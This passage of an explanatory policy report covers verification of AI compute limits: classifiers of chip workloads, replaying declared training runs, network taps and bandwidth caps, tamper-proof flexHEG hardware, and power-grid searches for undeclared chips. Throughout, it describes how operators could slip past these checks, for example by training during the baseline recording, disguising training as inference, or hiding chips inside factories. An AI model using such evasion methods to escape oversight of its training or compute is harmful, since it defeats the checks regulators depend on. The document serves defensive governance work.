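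False alarms are a bigger problem at large sites. If 3.06 per cent of samples are misclassified, a site with 8,000 chips and no training would have about 245 chips wrongly flagged at any moment. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 900 an hour across the site. A verifier would have to look for many chips behaving alike for days, as they do in a large training run. Rahman and Tajdari detected at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training on several chips at once, but nobody has published such a test on thousands of chips.

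Kimpson also found that an operator could defeat the monitor by secretly training a model while the verifier was recording "normal" work, because the monitor would then treat training as normal. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level cut detection of one hidden run to zero. The monitor raised no extra false alarms and still detected undisguised training, so a simple test wouldn't have revealed the problem. To prevent this, the verifier would have to control what ran during the recording.

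*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers a harder case, in which the verifier trusts neither the chip nor the computer it's installed in. The paper finds that response times and memory behaviour correlate with how busy the chip is, but it doesn't offer a complete method of enforcement.

Splitting a run over four countries wouldn't hide it from these classifiers, because with DiLoCo each site runs ordinary training steps between exchanges. Using reinforcement learning might hide it, because a classifier would probably label the machines that generate attempts as doing inference. In a run like INTELLECT-2, about 80 per cent of the work could be left out of the count.

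A classifier also can't determine whether training at two sites belongs to one model. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore consider classification too coarse to verify most rules on its own. To check a company's claims about a particular training run, a verifier needs evidence about the model itself.

### Repeating part of a declared run

Much of the work on this problem goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposed the following system:

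1. Each accelerator's built-in software occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and regular checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random and reads their logs. The logs can hold hashes, so the inspector doesn't see the weights.
4. For each snapshot, the developer supplies the transcript of the run that it says produced the weights.
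5. The two sides securely repeat parts of that run and check that they get matching weights.

Random selection works well for large runs. If a company used 1,000 of its 32,000 chips for a hidden run, an inspector who examined 100 chips at random would have about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one chip used in the run (1 − (31/32)^100). If the hidden run used 10 chips, the chance would be about 3 per cent.

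This method has an advantage for jobs that move, because it tracks the weights rather than the job's name. Suppose an engineer moves train-7's checkpoint to Malaysia and restarts it as train-8. The first snapshot there already contains a partly trained model, so the developer has to explain where it came from. A run split across four sites with DiLoCo would also be hard to pass off as four small runs, because the inspector couldn't reproduce the Malaysian weights after an exchange without the updates from the other three sites.

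A developer might still invent a transcript that leads to the right weights. Baker and colleagues list tests for such fakes as an unsolved problem. The calculations also have to run on computers that both sides trust. For this, Baker and colleagues suggest small "trusted clusters", where the verifier controls the machines and the developer controls what information leaves the building. This would be reasonable between two governments, but a lot of effort for a routine export licence.

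The snapshots depend on secure chips, but Shavit noted in 2023 that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of accelerators, many of which lacked the necessary features. For those chips, a verifier could repeat parts of the declared work and use power sensors to check that it left no time for other work.

### Watching or limiting the network

Baker and colleagues describe network taps, which copy a random sample of the data passing between accelerators. A verifier can then compare the sample with what the declared job should produce. Both sides would inspect the taps beforehand to rule out spying or sabotage.

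Taps between servers could be added to existing data centres, but they would miss traffic inside each server. Capturing that traffic too would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware that links the chips. The verifier would also need unencrypted traffic or the key to it, which would create a new target for thieves. As of 2025, nobody had worked out how to prove from such traffic that a cluster ran only the declared job.

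A simpler idea is to limit the traffic. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting accelerators in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The outside links would be fast enough to send users text answers but too slow to exchange gradients.

In 2024, serving a chatbot took much less bandwidth between sites than training a model. A group of chips producing 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, would need about 3 megabits a second. Conventional training of a trillion-parameter model between two sites needs about 1.6 terabits a second, or 500,000 times as much. Exchanging results only every 500 steps reduces that to 3.2 gigabits. If the compression used for Covenant-72B worked equally well at this scale, training would need about 22 megabits, only seven times as much as the chatbot. A regulator could still set a limit between the two, but it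 would have to be much more precise and be revised as compression improved.

Such a limit would also stop most moves of the kind described for train-7. At 10 megabits a second, its 14-terabyte checkpoint would take about 130 days to leave the group, so someone would have to carry it out on disks. Inspectors would need to check that nobody added a faster cable.

### Chips that enforce the rule themselves

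The most ambitious proposal builds the verifier into the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call this flexHEG. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes its two parts, a "Guarantee Processor" that monitors the accelerator and a "Secure Enclosure" that protects both from tampering. It would work like this:

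1. The manufacturer seals the accelerator and the extra processor in the enclosure.
2. The processor watches the accelerator's instructions and data transfers.
3. It compares them with rules that the parties have agreed, such as a limit on FLOP, and that they can update later.
4. It signs a statement that the job complied, or blocks the job if it didn't.

To enforce a limit on total training compute, the processors would have to carry the count from one site to another. They could attach a signed running total to the checkpoint. If train-7 had used 6 × 10^25 FLOP when it left Virginia, the processors in Malaysia would start from that number and stop at the limit. A developer could try to delete the total and present the weights as new, so the processors would have to refuse any trained model that arrived without one, which would cause trouble for people who use freely downloadable models.

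*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (June 2025) still called flexHEGs "conceptual". Baker and colleagues report $4.1 million in research grants for flexHEGs in 2024, a tiny amount compared with the cost of the chips that flexHEGs would govern.

The record of secure hardware is also a reason for caution. Researchers led by a graduate student broke one of Intel's security modules in 2020 despite its high certification, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies in 2024. Baker and colleagues therefore prefer several independent kinds of evidence. Their "six layers" are security features in the chips, network taps, power and other physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think states could eventually build all six, but that evading the technical ones will remain possible until engineers make substantial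 progress.

### Chips that nobody declared

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that strong monitoring of what chips do could reduce the need for export controls. If an accelerator in Shenzhen blocked every forbidden job, the United States would have less reason to care about its location. They add that governments might need extremely high confidence in the hardware before relaxing their rules.

The argument is sound for chips with a working lock, but the smuggled and older chips that escape attestation have no lock either. Baker and colleagues point out that locked chips help with hidden data centres only after inspectors have found the chip factories and perhaps the older clusters. Inspectors also need to know where the locked chips are to check whether anyone has opened the enclosures. On-chip rules could make location less important for some chips, but inspectors would still need an inventory.

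An inventory could follow a random sample of chips from the factory to their destruction, checking each one's owner and location. A government could look for chips missing from the inventory by monitoring electricity use. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that even 16 H100s, with their servers and cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. The chips also run day and night, whereas most businesses use much less power after closing time. Among measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 0.8 per cent had a similarly constant load, few enough for inspectors to visit.

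Electricity companies already look for hidden power use in this way. In British Columbia, about 4,000 cannabis farms were once stealing power, each using roughly as much as a 16-chip site. The local utility compared readings along its lines to find the losses and cut the theft by more than 80 per cent. Malaysia's power company detected 5,133 thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025. But an owner of hidden accelerators might pay the bill, which would remove the simplest clue, unbilled electricity.

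The owner could also hide the chips inside a factory that uses at least five times as much power as they do. On Parshall's figures, each 8,000-chip site in the four-site run would draw about 13 megawatts, so the factory would have to use at least 65. Few buildings use that much, and satellites can readily find a separate site above about 10 megawatts. Smaller sites are easier to hide, but the owner would need more of them, and inspectors have to find only one to learn that the network exists. In many of Parshall's scenarios, inspectors would need to carry out about as many inspections as the US workplace-safety agency, roughly 30,000 a year, to have a good chance of finding one.

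That estimate is for the United States and leaves out sites that generate their own power. Finding a run spread over four countries would take a similar search in each one, and a government that wanted to host the run could choose not to search.

People may be easier to find than chips. Baker and colleagues count 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, and any of them might report a violation. Building secret sites in several countries would involve even more people, although companies may need fewer as AI takes over engineering work.

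### Privacy, cost and small workloads

Customers have good reasons not to want their jobs monitored. Rahman and Tajdari argue that their nine counters reveal nothing about a customer's data, code or weights. This is persuasive for readings taken once a second, but less so for fast external probes. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals to recover a model's design and even its weights, so a regulator's probe could also be used for spying. Processing the signal on-site and releasing only an alarm would reduce this risk.

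Provisioning audits raise a different concern, because a shared database would show competitors how much computing each company buys. To limit this, an independent auditor could hold the data and include only very large customers. Reuel and colleagues still list classifying computing jobs reliably while protecting customers' privacy as an open problem.

Reading the built-in counters adds almost no overhead, while a more detailed monitoring tool slows a job by a factor of at least 13. A precise count from external sensors would require them on millions of chips, though one per server rack would give a rough count. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost $120 billion, more than 250 times the $450 million that the Trump administration has requested for BIS in 2027. The realistic options for existing chips are therefore audits, counters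 and some sensors.

The objection about small workloads is harder to answer. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need much computing. A laboratory could adapt an existing model on a few chips, far below any reporting threshold. Shavit adds that once someone has trained a dangerous model, others can copy it without being detected and run it on ordinary gaming hardware. Policing that would mean monitoring people's personal computers, which Shavit considers unacceptable.

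Supporters reply that new abilities tend to appear first in the largest models. Baker and colleagues expect any fixed level of ability to become cheaper to reach over time, so they see verification as a way to give governments time to prepare defences. This is a good argument for counting the computation in very large runs. But counting doesn't help BIS enforce its 2025 guidance on models for weapons and military intelligence, because that guidance applies to models of any size.
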